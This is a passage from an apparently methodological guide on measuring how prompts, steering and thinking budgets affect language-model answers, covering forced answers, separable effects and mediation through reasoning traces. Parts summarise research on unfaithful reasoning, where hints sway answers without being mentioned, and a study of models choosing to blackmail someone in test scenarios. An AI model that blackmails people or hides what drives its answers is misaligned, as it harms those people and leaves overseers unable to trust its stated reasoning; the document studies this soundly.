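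Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect does not generally give the effect that passes through the intermediate variable, as *Average Controlled and Average Natural Micro Direct Effects in Summary Causal Graphs* (2024) points out. Suppose a prompt leaves every trace unchanged, and the model gets 90% of items right with or without the prompt. With an empty trace, it gets 70% right without the prompt and 50% with it. The total effect is zero, and the controlled direct effect at an empty trace is −20 points. Subtracting gives 20 points, which can't be an effect through the trace because the prompt doesn't change the trace.

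### Raising the token limit

The simplest design is to rerun both conditions with a limit high enough that almost no run reaches it. The difference in accuracy is then the forced-answer effect for reasoning that the model finishes by itself.

The token limit can change whether thinking appears to help or hurt. On MATH-500, Nie and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B scored 54.8% with thinking and 68.4% without it at 2,048 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, the scores were 71.0% and 68.6%, so a loss of 13.6 points became a gain of 2.4. Even with 4,096 tokens, the model finished only 127 thinking traces when it attempted 284 of the harder items. The gain is also small compared with the variation between runs. Another thinking run at 2,048 tokens, on different hardware and with a different seed, scored 44.0% instead of 54.8%.

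A token limit that suits one test may be far too low for another. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, a reasoning model based on Llama-8B failed to reach an answer by itself on only 1.4% of GSM8K items. On MATH-500, it gave no final answer on 22% of items, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

Setting a stopping rule in advance is useful, but the rule may fail. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, planned to raise the limit in steps of 256 tokens until 90% of runs finished, up to a maximum of 2,048. None of their four combinations of model and test reached 90%, so they used 2,048 tokens for all four. The unfinished runs still require worst-case bounds.

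### Requesting an answer from an unfinished trace

The researcher can end the reasoning early by inserting the marker that closes the trace, adding words such as "Answer:", and letting the model continue. The answer then reflects only the reasoning done so far and may differ from the one the model would give after finishing its trace.

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Entertain, then Cancel*, a study of how models interpret words such as "some". A listener who hears "Some boys play" usually concludes that not all of them do, although the sentence is logically true even if all of them play. They asked Qwen3-8B whether the speaker believes that not all boys play, then cut its traces at successive points and asked for an answer at each. With an empty trace, the model chose the "not all" reading on 35.8% of items. This rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens and fell to 1.1%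 at the end. In 67.4% of traces, the model chose this reading at one or more early cuts but rejected it in the final answer.

The estimated effect of thinking therefore depends on when the researcher stops it. In separate runs, a 128-token thinking budget raised the share of "not all" readings by 37.2 points compared with no thinking. A 1,024-token budget lowered it by 21.8 points, and letting the model finish lowered it by 28.2. Each figure can be correct for its amount of reasoning, but the 128-token result is a poor estimate of the effect of finished reasoning.

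The request can influence the answer. Kou and colleagues used a stop phrase that mentions limited time, which might push a model towards a quick guess. The phrase seems to have had little influence, since inserting only the closing marker at 1,024 tokens changed the effect from −21.8 to −24.4 points. Requests can also fail to produce a valid answer, as they did at one or more cuts in 1,163 traces from Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers dropped those traces, which brings back the selection that forced answers are meant to remove.

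Unequal truncation causes a further problem even when every request succeeds. Gao and colleagues compared two ways of training small reasoning models. GRPO rewards correct answers, while PRDO trains the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options after its reasoning. In GSM8K-Verify, one of their tests, the model judges whether a proposed answer to a mathematics problem is right. In thinking mode with a limit of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B reached the limit on 25.7% of these items after PRDO and 12.5% after GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, it did so on 41.9% of items after PRDO and 35.5% after GRPO.

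Every run received a score, but more of the PRDO model's scores came from unfinished traces. If both models were right on 80% of items when the trace finished and on 50% when it didn't, then with the truncation rates from GSM8K-Verify, the PRDO model would score 72.3% and the GRPO model 76.3%. That four-point gap would come from longer traces alone. Gao and colleagues therefore treat their thinking-mode comparison as descriptive.

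Researchers can ask the model for an answer at the same points in both conditions, for instance after 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, and use the final answer for any trace that has already ended. Each comparison then covers all items and measures the difference in accuracy when the model may reason for at most that many tokens. This is better than comparing only the finished traces, because training affects which traces finish.

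### Giving the answer its own budget

Nie and colleagues give unfinished traces a separate answering step with its own token budget, so a long trace can't use up the tokens needed for the answer. On MATH-500, a system with this step scored 74.0% with a reasoning limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with 71.0% for thinking mode with a 4,096-token limit shared between reasoning and answer.

These two figures differ in more than the separate budget. Like their GSM8K system, this one first tries each item in non-thinking mode, which settled 216 of the 500 items. The other 284 went to thinking mode, where 127 traces finished. The remaining 157 went to the answering step, which got 51.6% of them right. The fairer comparison is with a two-stage system that makes the same first attempt but has a shared limit in thinking mode.

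| Set-up on MATH-500 | Limit of 2,048 | Limit of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking mode | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| Thinking mode, shared limit | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Two-stage system, shared limit | 55.0% | 71.8% |
| Two-stage system, separate answer budget | 67.2% | 74.0% |

In the fairer comparison, separating the budgets adds 2.2 points at 4,096 tokens. That is 11 items out of 500 and may be due to chance. At 2,048 tokens, where 259 of the 284 traces were unfinished, separating the budgets adds 12.2 points.

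The gain also depends on the answering step. When Nie and colleagues gave this step its own 512 tokens and let it retry after a failure, accuracy at the 4,096-token limit was 78.8%, compared with 72.4% for the matching system with a shared limit. The system with the separate budget correctly answered 63 items that the other missed, and missed 31 that the other answered correctly, so the paired 95% interval for the 6.4-point difference is about 2.6 to 10.2 points. A study that uses forced answers therefore has to specify the answering prompt, the token budget for the answering step and any retries as part of the estimand.

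An answering step can also use a trace poorly. On GSM8K, Nie and colleagues gave thinking mode 256 tokens and the answering step another 256, and accuracy was 67.6%. Non-thinking mode scored 87.0% with 256 tokens. The combined output averaged 263 tokens, and thinking runs at that limit average 255, so the answering step used about eight. It apparently just stated a number from the unfinished trace, while non-thinking mode's answers averaged 147 tokens, which left room for some working.

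The opposite error can occur when the answering step has a large budget. The step may solve problems from scratch, leading the researcher to credit the trace for the answers. Running the same step with an empty trace shows how often it can solve the problems on its own.

Nie and colleagues also tried reserving 256 of 512 tokens for the answer within a single thinking run. Accuracy was 56.0% with and without the reservation. They take this as evidence that the problem was the traces rather than a lack of room for the answer. But the average length and the share of runs that reached the token limit were also identical, so the reservation may not have taken effect.

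### Scoring fixed options by probability

With multiple-choice items, the researcher can skip the written answer and use the option to which the model gives the highest probability. Every item then has a scorable answer in both conditions. However, the comparison measures how the intervention changes the ranking of the options at one position in the text, and the top-ranked option may differ from the answer the model would write.

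Removing an answer option forces the model to choose among the rest. In their steering study on BBQ, Li and colleagues scored the same items with and without the "unknown" option. On age items, the change in stereotyped choices was highly significant with "unknown" available (p = 4 × 10⁻¹²) but not without it (p = 0.10). This fits the earlier finding that withheld answers accounted for the whole fall in stereotyped answers about age.

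On the 600 items where the scoring rule changed the size of the shift to "unknown", it also changed the apparent effect of steering on stereotypes. Steering lowered the stereotype rate by 6.7 points when Li and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of an option's tokens, left it unchanged when they added them up, and raised it by 1.4 points when they used only the first token. When the rules disagree like this, the researcher should also let the model write its answers to a sample of items and check which rule best matches those answers.

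### Requested and realised reasoning

Setting a thinking budget does not guarantee that the model reasons for that long. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) asked four reasoning models questions about business decisions under several token ceilings and recorded how many reasoning tokens each call used.

| Requested ceiling | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
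| 1,024 | 116 | 437 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 118 | 575 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 118 | 620 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

GPT-5.1 accepts only an effort level, so the service relaying the requests converted each token ceiling to a level. All three ceilings produced almost the same amount of reasoning, so if GPT-5.1's answers don't change between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens, that isn't evidence about the effect of longer reasoning. Claude stayed within every ceiling. Nothing enforced the ceiling for DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3, and 79% of DeepSeek-R1's calls and 52% of Qwen3's exceeded 1,024 tokens. With a ceiling of zero, DeepSeek-R1 still used 1,188 tokens on average.

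Kraishan therefore related the models' susceptibility to decision biases to the number of tokens they used, rather than to the ceiling. This measures the reasoning more accurately but no longer compares conditions the experimenter assigned. The number of tokens used is a post-treatment variable, and whatever made a model reason longer may also have affected its answer. Kraishan fitted a separate trend for each item, but this removes only stable differences between items. The effect of the requested ceiling is not subject to this bias, so a study should report it alongside the number of tokens used.

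A thinking switch can change the prompt as well as the reasoning. For Qwen3, turning thinking off adds an empty thinking block to the template. Kou and colleagues compared finished thinking with two no-reasoning baselines, the model's own switch and an empty block they forced. The effect on "some" was −28.2 points with the switch and −39.7 with the forced block. For "or", which people usually take to mean "not both", the effects were −36.4 and −33.3. All four effects are negative, but their size depends on the baseline. Sampling error may explain part of the difference, since the two baselines for "some" were only three points apart on a larger set of 300 items.

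### Splitting the intervention into components

Many prompts combine an instruction about reasoning with one about layout. The researcher can separate these instructions and estimate the effect of each, instead of forcing answers. Stensrud, Young and colleagues developed this idea for medical trials in *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (2019).

Stensrud and colleagues use the example of an oestrogen drug for prostate cancer. The drug suppresses testosterone, which should reduce deaths from the cancer, but it also promotes blood clots, which cause deaths from heart disease. Patients who die of heart disease cannot die of prostate cancer, so the drug could appear to prevent cancer deaths just by causing other deaths first. Stensrud and colleagues imagine splitting the drug into a component that acts on the cancer and another that acts on other causes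 of death. Some treatments come close to having only the cancer component, because they stop testosterone production without raising the risk of heart disease.

A trial with four groups, one for each combination of the two components, would identify the separable effects directly. An ordinary trial has only two of those groups, the full drug and the placebo, so estimating the effects from it requires assumptions that it cannot test, such as that no unmeasured trait like smoking affects both causes of death. Separable effects do not require a way to prevent all the other deaths, as a controlled direct effect would, and *Causal treatment effect decompositions with time-to-event outcomes under competing events* (2026) notes that controlled effects have no meaning within this framework.

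With a prompt, the researcher can simply run all four combinations. Suppose that they give these accuracies over all items, with missing answers counted as wrong:

| | Old layout instruction | New layout instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Old reasoning instruction | 60% | 52% |
| New reasoning instruction | 66% | 55% |

The full prompt lowers accuracy by five points, from 60% to 55%. The new reasoning instruction raises accuracy by six points with the old layout and three with the new one. The new layout lowers it by eight points with the old reasoning instruction and 11 with the new one. The total change is therefore either 6 − 11 or 3 − 8, depending on which change is counted first. Either way, the researcher would do best to keep the new reasoning instruction and drop the layout instruction, but couldn't learn this by comparing only the two complete prompts.

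The four runs also show whether the reasoning instruction changes which items get an answer. If it never does under a fixed layout, both runs answer the same items, and the difference in accuracy on those items is a causal effect. *Causal Inference for All* (2026) discusses the medical counterpart, called the conditional separable effect. Unlike the effect in the always-answered group, the conditional separable effect can be defined without knowing what the same unit would do under two different treatments.

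A reasoning instruction may fail this check, for instance by lengthening traces until they reach the token limit. Its effect on all-items accuracy is still well defined because the researcher assigned it separately, but that effect reflects missing answers as well as better or worse ones. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) extends the framework to treatments whose components affect shared causes of both outcomes. In such cases, the effects no longer separate cleanly into one that bypasses the competing event and one that passes through it.

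Some interventions may be impossible to split usefully. Stensrud and colleagues give the example of statins, which appear to reduce both deaths and dementia by lowering cholesterol. To separate the two effects, they had to imagine a surgical implant that carries cholesterol past the small vessels of the brain. The thinking switch poses a similar problem, because the longer trace can both improve the answer and use up the tokens needed to give it.

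### A steering direction designed to preserve the answer rate

A steering vector has no separate instructions to remove. Li and colleagues found that steering against stereotypes made models answer "unknown" more often. They then tried to build a direction that would change which group the models chose without changing how often they answered "unknown".

They calculated how the score of each option responds to a small change in the model's activations, which is the score's gradient. Let g_A, g_S and g_U be the average gradients for the anti-stereotype, stereotype and "unknown" options. The difference g = g_A − g_S points towards activations that favour the anti-stereotype option. They then removed the part of g that would also move the "unknown" score:

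w = g − (g · ĝ_U) ĝ_U,

where ĝ_U is g_U scaled to length 1. Steering removes each activation's component along w, just as it did with the original direction. The formula protects the "unknown" score only against small changes, so strong steering can still move it.

On Qwen2.5-7B, with question templates not used to build the directions, the original direction raised the rate of "unknown" answers by 7.1 points and the new one lowered it by 0.5 points. Accuracy on items with a determinate answer was 48.3% without steering, 45.8% with the original direction and 49.3% with the new one. The new direction also did less damage to general ability. MMLU accuracy fell from 54.5% to 53.8% with the new direction and to 42.5% with the original.

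Li and colleagues describe this as a 14-fold reduction in the change to the answer rate, but increases and decreases partly cancel in that average. With the new direction, the "unknown" rate fell by 4.1 points for nationality and rose by 3.0 for gender identity. The average absolute change across the 11 categories was 7.6 points with the original direction and 1.5 with the new one, a five-fold reduction.

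They also report that the part of the fall in the stereotype rate due to different answers averaged 1.6 points for the new direction, four times the 0.4 points for the original. Neither average describes a typical category. The original direction's average is small because large effects cancel, including a rise of 28.3 points for socioeconomic status and a fall of 16.0 points for disability, and gender identity alone accounts for two thirds of the new direction's total.

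An ablation casts doubt on the explanation for the improvement. On 500 age items, the researchers protected the score of a different option instead of "unknown", and then protected no option's score. Every version lowered the "unknown" rate by 0.9 points, while the original direction raised it by 2.9. The benefit therefore seems to come from building the direction out of gradients, not from the step meant to preserve the answer rate.

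The new direction might have fewer side effects simply because it is weaker. On the same items, it changed the answers by −3.1 points, compared with −13.2 for the original direction. But strength does not seem to be the whole explanation, because in the test on all 11 categories, the original direction still raised the "unknown" rate by 1.6 points at a quarter of the strength. Comparing the directions at strengths that change the answers equally would settle the question.

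The new direction failed on Llama-3.2-3B. Across five categories, the original direction raised the "unknown" rate by only 4.4 points, and different answers lowered the stereotype rate by 5.0 points. The new direction cut the rise to 0.2 points, but different answers now raised the stereotype rate by 1.2 points. The new direction removed the benefit along with a small side effect, so a researcher should measure how much a steering direction changes the answer rate before replacing it.

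## Measuring how much of the effect passes through the reasoning

Some interventions can't be split into parts and tested separately. A hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is B" can change the reasoning trace, which then changes the answer, or it can change the answer directly, whatever the trace contains. Causal mediation analysis divides the effect between these two paths. The trace is called the mediator because it lies on the indirect path. Since the trace is text, a researcher can copy it from one prompt to another and measure how much of the effect carries over.

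### Natural direct and indirect effects

In 1992 the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland defined the pure direct effect as the effect a treatment would have if the mediator kept the value it takes without the treatment. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* illustrates this with the part of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks that does not involve high blood pressure. Pearl adopted the definition in a paper that first appeared in 2001, and renamed the quantity the natural direct effect. The natural direct effect keeps each unit's mediator at that unit's own value without the treatment, whereas a controlled direct effect sets the mediator to the same value for everyone. In Pearl's example of a drug that works only with aspirin, the natural direct effect is zero for a patient who takes aspirin only when treated.

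Let Y(a, M(b)) be the outcome when the model answers under condition a from a trace it wrote under condition b, with 0 for control and 1 for treated. The natural direct effect is the direct effect defined earlier:

E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))].

The natural indirect effect keeps the control prompt and changes the trace:

E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))].

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl proves that the total equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from treated back to control. The negative of that reverse effect is E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))], which Robins and Greenland called the total indirect effect. This is the remainder we called the indirect effect in the earlier section on choosing an estimand. It measures the trace's influence with the hint in the prompt, whereas the indirect effect in this section measures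 it without the hint.

### Running the four combinations

The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate a trace for each item under each condition.
2. Insert each trace after each of the two prompts, close it, and request an answer.
3. Record the outcome for all four combinations of prompt and trace.
4. Average each combination over the items.

With a hint, a convenient outcome is the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer, since every run then has a value. Suppose the averages are as follows:

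| | Trace written without the hint | Trace written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The total effect is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The natural direct effect is 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25, and the natural indirect effect is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. The remaining 0.15 is the interaction, the extra increase that appears only when the hint and the trace it produced are both present.

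The share of the effect that passes through the trace therefore depends on whether the indirect effect includes the interaction. The share is 33% without the interaction (an indirect effect of 0.20) and 58% with it (a total indirect effect of 0.35). Reporting all four averages lets readers calculate either. Shares also stop being meaningful when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, as Mahale points out. With a direct effect of −0.30 and an indirect effect of +0.40, the total is 0.10 and the share through the trace is 400%.

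A trace takes much longer to generate than an answer, so it makes sense to use each trace with both prompts. When the model samples its tokens, the researcher should generate several traces per item and condition, average the results within each item, and use the paired standard errors described earlier. Inserting each trace back into its own prompt tests the software, because the answers should match the original runs apart from sampling and numerical noise.

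If the token limit covers the whole output, the inserted trace has to count towards it. Otherwise, the model would be able to answer after a long treated trace that originally left no room for an answer, and the indirect effect would exclude the loss from truncation.

### Confounding between the trace and the answer

Randomly assigning the intervention is not enough to identify these effects, because anything that influences both the mediator and the outcome can look like an effect of the mediator. Robins and Greenland pointed out that, in medicine, giving a patient the drug while holding their aspirin at its untreated level would also require first observing the same patient without treatment. Pearl therefore also assumes that, among patients with the same background, the outcome at any fixed level of aspirin is independent of how much aspirin they would have taken untreated.

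An experiment on a language model can meet this requirement by design. With fixed weights, the answer depends only on the prompt, the text of the trace and a fresh random draw. Item difficulty influences the answer too, but only through the question in the prompt and through what the trace contains. When the mediator is the whole trace, nothing hidden is left to confound it. For each item, the direct effect is then

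Σₘ P(m | control) · (E[Y | treated prompt, m] − E[Y | control prompt, m]),

where m runs over possible traces. Sampling control traces and answering from each under both prompts estimates this sum.

The argument fails when the mediator is a summary of the trace, such as its length or whether the model reasoned at all. Suppose half the items are easy and half hard. The model reasons on 20% of the easy items and 80% of the hard ones, and it gets 90% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones right whether it reasons or not. Runs with reasoning are then 50% correct and runs without it 80% correct. If an intervention raises the share of runs with reasoning from 50% to 70%, the corresponding formula for the indirect effect,

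Σₘ E[Y | control, m] · (P(m | treated) − P(m | control)),

gives a loss of 0.20 × 30 = 6 points, although reasoning makes no difference on any item.

Comparing runs of the same item removes confounding by difficulty but not by content. One 600-token trace may contain a correct derivation and another a repeated mistake. A steering vector that makes a model backtrack changes both the trace's length and its content, so an analysis that holds only length fixed counts the change in content as a direct effect.

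### Interventional effects

If the mediator has to be a summary, researchers can estimate a weaker quantity. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) describes standardized direct effects, in which the mediator is drawn at random from a chosen distribution among units with the same background. Effects of this kind are now usually called interventional effects. The natural direct effect is a special case that requires a further condition. In one of the paper's examples, it has no definite meaning because it is unclear whether the direct effect starts before or after another variable that the treatment affects. When the mediator is trace length, trace content can be such a variable.

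For length, the researcher would draw a value at random from the reasoning lengths recorded for similar items under the control prompt, make the model reason for that long under both prompts, and compare the answers. This doesn't require knowing what length a given run would have had. But the result depends on how the researcher sets the length, since cutting off a long trace and asking for a short one produce different text.

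An interventional effect describes a shift in a distribution, so it can be nonzero even when no item has an indirect effect. Suppose an intervention lengthens the traces on half the items, where accuracy is 50% at either length. On the other half, traces stay short, although long ones would raise accuracy from 50% to 90%. The intervention changes no answers. But if the researcher draws lengths from the pooled treated distribution, half the items that would benefit from long traces get them, and average accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. Drawing each item's length from its own runs gives the correct indirect effect of zero. When the mediator is the whole trace, drawing from an item's own control traces gives the natural direct effect, so the researcher doesn't need the weaker interventional effect.

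### What can go wrong when moving a trace

When the intervention is steering, the researcher has to turn it on or off separately for the trace and the answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) steered models towards a "yes" or "no" answer at every token after the prompt, including the answer. They acknowledge that part of the effect may come from steering the answer token directly, and suggest stopping the steering before the final-answer phrase.

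Switching off the steering before the model writes its answer may not be enough to isolate the effect of the trace's words. A model stores its activations for each token it has processed and uses them when it writes later tokens, so the stored activations from a steered trace can carry the steering into the answer. To measure what the words contribute, the researcher has to have the model read the text again from the start with steering off. If the researcher reuses the stored activations, the mediator is the words plus the activations, and the indirect effect includes influence that a reader of the trace could not see.

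*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaces the activations at trace tokens and compares the loss in performance with the loss from matched replacements elsewhere. In some settings the trace-specific loss was close to zero, even though the model had written plausible reasoning. These results can differ from those of moving the trace's text, because a model may process the same text differently after a hint, and moving the text counts that difference as part of the direct effect.

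An empty trace is a valid value of the mediator. Inserting it under the other prompt shows how the model answers without reasoning. If empty traces are dropped, the analysis loses the items where the intervention stopped the model from reasoning. Hidden traces are harder to handle because some commercial services return only a summary. A model given that summary may write a new hidden trace before answering, so the researcher cannot hold the reasoning fixed.

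The inserted text may also be unlike anything the model would write in its new setting. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this in scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing. They inserted sentences into its traces expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other models or other traces of the same model had little effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. Sentences the model itself generated at the point of insertion had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of the handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11.4% of the model's own.

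Foreign text can therefore make the trace look less influential than it is. For example, a trace that refers to "the professor" is foreign to a prompt that mentions no professor. Researchers can measure how foreign a trace is by comparing the probability the model assigns to it under its original prompt and under the new one. Mahale recommends reporting these probabilities separately for each combination of prompt and trace. In Mahale's constructed chain of steps, the system would have produced the later step's original value about 90% of the time if the earlier step was unchanged, but only about 10% of the time if it had changed. The average of the two is one half however reliable the chain is, so it hides the problem.

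### Hints that the trace never mentions

A hint can influence a model's reasoning without appearing in it. Yet when a hint changes the answer and the trace does not mention the hint, researchers often conclude that the trace is a rationalization of an answer the model already had. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) used mediation analysis to test that inference.

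They used questions from three tests: ARC-Easy (2,376 questions), OpenbookQA (500) and StrategyQA (229). The main experiments covered two Llama models, with three and eight billion parameters, and a four-billion-parameter Gemma model. They repeated the work on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and with Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. The hint pointed to a randomly chosen option other than the model's original answer and took one of three forms:

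- Professor: a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours the option.
- Metadata: the answer given in XML tags.
- Black Squares: marks beside the right options in four worked examples and beside the suggested option in the question.

With x and x_h for the prompts without and with the hint, c and c_h for the traces they produce, and p_h for the probability of the hinted answer, the formulas are

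direct effect = E[p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)]

indirect effect = E[p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)].

With the Professor hint, the indirect effect differed significantly from zero for all three smaller models on all three tests, even though the traces never mentioned the hint. A trace can therefore carry a hint's influence without mentioning it. The indirect effect was larger than the direct effect for the eight-billion-parameter Llama on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA, and smaller for Gemma on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy. Direct effects were generally larger with Metadata, which states the answer outright, and indirect effects were generally larger with Black Squares. The size of the influence carried by the trace is less certain, because the analysis selects runs based on events that the hint can affect.

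#### Runs that switched to the hinted answer

The study's main evaluation keeps only the runs that switched to the hinted answer, and the mediation analysis, which is meant to divide the "prediction change", seems to do the same. With the Professor hint on ARC-Easy, Gemma changed to the hinted answer on 1,427 of the 2,376 questions (60%) and the smaller Llama on 161 (7%). The effects estimated for the two models therefore describe very different sets of questions, and neither is an average over all 2,376.

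This selection can also create an indirect effect where none exists. Suppose that 30% of a model's traces on a question lead to B and the rest to A, with or without a hint. The researcher runs the model once without a hint, gets A, and therefore hints at B. If the researcher then keeps only hinted runs that end in B, replacing the unhinted trace with a trace from one of these runs raises the probability of B from near zero to near one. The estimated indirect effect is almost 100 percentage points, although the hint did nothing. Keeping every hinted run would still give an estimate of about 30 points, because 30% of the hinted traces lead to B, while the unhinted trace led to A.

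Zaman and Srivastava used greedy decoding, which removes the random draws, but any change to the prompt can still lead to a different trace. A better design would keep every item and generate new control traces after choosing the hinted option. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the prompt would show how often answers change for reasons unrelated to the hint.

#### Empty traces and traces that mention the hint

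The eight-billion-parameter Llama often wrote no reasoning when given a hint. In a separate test that replaces the trace with three dots, Zaman and Srivastava could use only 109 of this model's 1,123 eligible runs with the Metadata hint on ARC-Easy, largely because the other traces were empty or contained only end markers. They left the model out of the Black Squares mediation analysis on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA for the same reason. But if a hint stops a model from reasoning, it has changed the mediator, and the indirect effect should include that change.

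The mediation analysis also appears to drop any trace that contains words from the hint. That suits a question about unmentioned hints, but giving the hint affects whether a trace mentions it. The filter left no traces to analyse for Qwen3-32B with the Professor hint on OpenbookQA. Identifying traces that mention the hint is also error-prone. In 100 hand-checked runs, the model that judged whether a trace acknowledged the hint found only 31% of the acknowledgements that people found.

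#### Negative indirect effects in Qwen3-32B

With the Metadata hint, Qwen3-32B's indirect effect was negative on both tests. When the prompt had no hint, the model was less likely to give the hinted answer after a trace written with the hint than after the original trace. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that traces in reasoning models may suppress the influence of implicit hints.

The test with three dots helps to explain this. On StrategyQA, Qwen3-32B kept the hinted answer in all 160 usable runs after its trace was removed, so the hint in the prompt was enough alone. The model may have reasoned towards its own answer and then given the hinted one anyway. The size of the negative effect cannot exceed the hinted answer's probability before the hint, which is at most one half when the model originally preferred another option. The two formulas leave out the combination of hinted prompt and hinted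 trace, so they do not measure how much the trace reduced the hint's effect while the hint was present.

#### Moving part of a trace

Macar and colleagues took reasoning traces that a model had written with a hint in the prompt, inserted them one sentence at a time into prompts without the hint, and let the model finish the reasoning. They used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model and 40 questions on which a professor's hint had raised the share of hinted answers by more than ten percentage points. For each question, they chose one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The model usually gave the hinted answer gradually more often as they inserted more of the trace. The word "Wait", which often appears when the model reconsiders, was 30% less common in traces written with the hint.

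The hint thus seems to influence many small steps rather than one decisive one. But any trace that ends in the hinted answer will tend to lead a model towards that answer, even if it was produced without a hint. Macar and colleagues ran each question 100 times without a hint, so a natural comparison would be the unhinted traces that ended in the same answer.

### Answers settled before the reasoning is written

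If a model's answer is fixed before it starts to reason, changing the reasoning trace should have little effect on that answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats as established that a model's activations encode its answer before it generates the reasoning text. Evidence from 2026 supports this claim for some tasks and contradicts it for others.

Cox and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict the final answer from the activations at the last token before the reasoning trace. They tested five instruction-tuned models on four yes-or-no tasks and scored the probes by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The AUC was at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms but 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most.

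A trace may still be able to change an answer that a probe can predict. In the anachronism task, the probes were nearly perfect, yet every model changed its answer more than half the time when Cox and colleagues gave it a trace edited to imply the opposite. They interpret this as evidence that contrary reasoning can override a settled answer. In mediation terms, the trace has a large effect on the answer in this task, even though the models' own traces seldom change it.

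A reasoning model's decision can also be readable in advance. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool, with an AUC above 0.90 before the first reasoning token. On one test, in runs where Qwen3-4B would not otherwise have called a tool, their strongest steering made it call one 62% of the time in thinking mode and 29% in non-thinking mode. The larger effect with thinking suggests part of it passes through the trace. However, the steering stayed on throughout, so it also acted on many more tokens in thinking mode.

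*Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite for a model that decides whether to intervene in a conversation. Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664, barely above the 0.631 from the text alone. With reasoning switched off, the AUC at the same position was 0.997. The model seems to decide during the trace when it can reason, and immediately when it has to answer directly.

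Researchers have also asked the model for its answer at successive points in the trace. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. They smoothed out brief flips, which occurred about three times per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions. The average includes a tool-selection task on which answers almost never changed, so a different mix of tasks would give a different figure.

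Difficulty accounts for much of the variation. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. Probes and requests for an early answer predicted the final answer well from the start on MMLU-Redux, but on GPQA-Diamond they began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. On arithmetic, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts an answer as settled only once it is correct and stays correct at every later point, and finds that this usually happens near the end of the trace.

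Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, report that the answer settles around the middle of the trace on average. It settled after 13% to 23% of the tokens for a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. But they dropped traces where the model was already right without reasoning, and those where reasoning raised its confidence in the right answer by less than 0.5. This removed many items whose answer was settled from the start. The average therefore covers only items where reasoning helped, and it can't be combined with the 32% from Datta and colleagues.

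They also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. Changing 20% of the numbers before the settling point left the answer intact in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for changes after it. When they changed half the numbers, these figures fell to 27% and 72%. Text after the settling point can therefore change the answer if enough of it is wrong, even if the text the model normally writes there does not.

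Another weakness of probes is that they may seem to detect a decision when they are only detecting the next word. When a model considers several candidate answers in its reasoning, it names each of them, and just before it writes a name, its activations must contain what it needs to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) demonstrate the problem in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. On a synthetic reasoning task, they trained one probe to predict the next candidate Qwen3.5-4B would name and another to predict its final answer, at points where the next candidate was wrong. The first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, close to chance.

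The order reversed for Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions in thinking mode, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next option named, even before the trace had mentioned any option. The model, task, positions and probe all differed between the two experiments, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. In an exploratory test on the synthetic task, Han and colleagues replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The model then named the new candidate next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%.

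## Checking a reported effect

A reader who has only the published paper can't rerun the model or rescore its outputs, but can still catch most of the problems described so far with six checks. These cover the answer rates, the denominator of each score, the truncation rates, the parser, the token limit, and whether the result holds with another answer format.

### Answer rates in each condition

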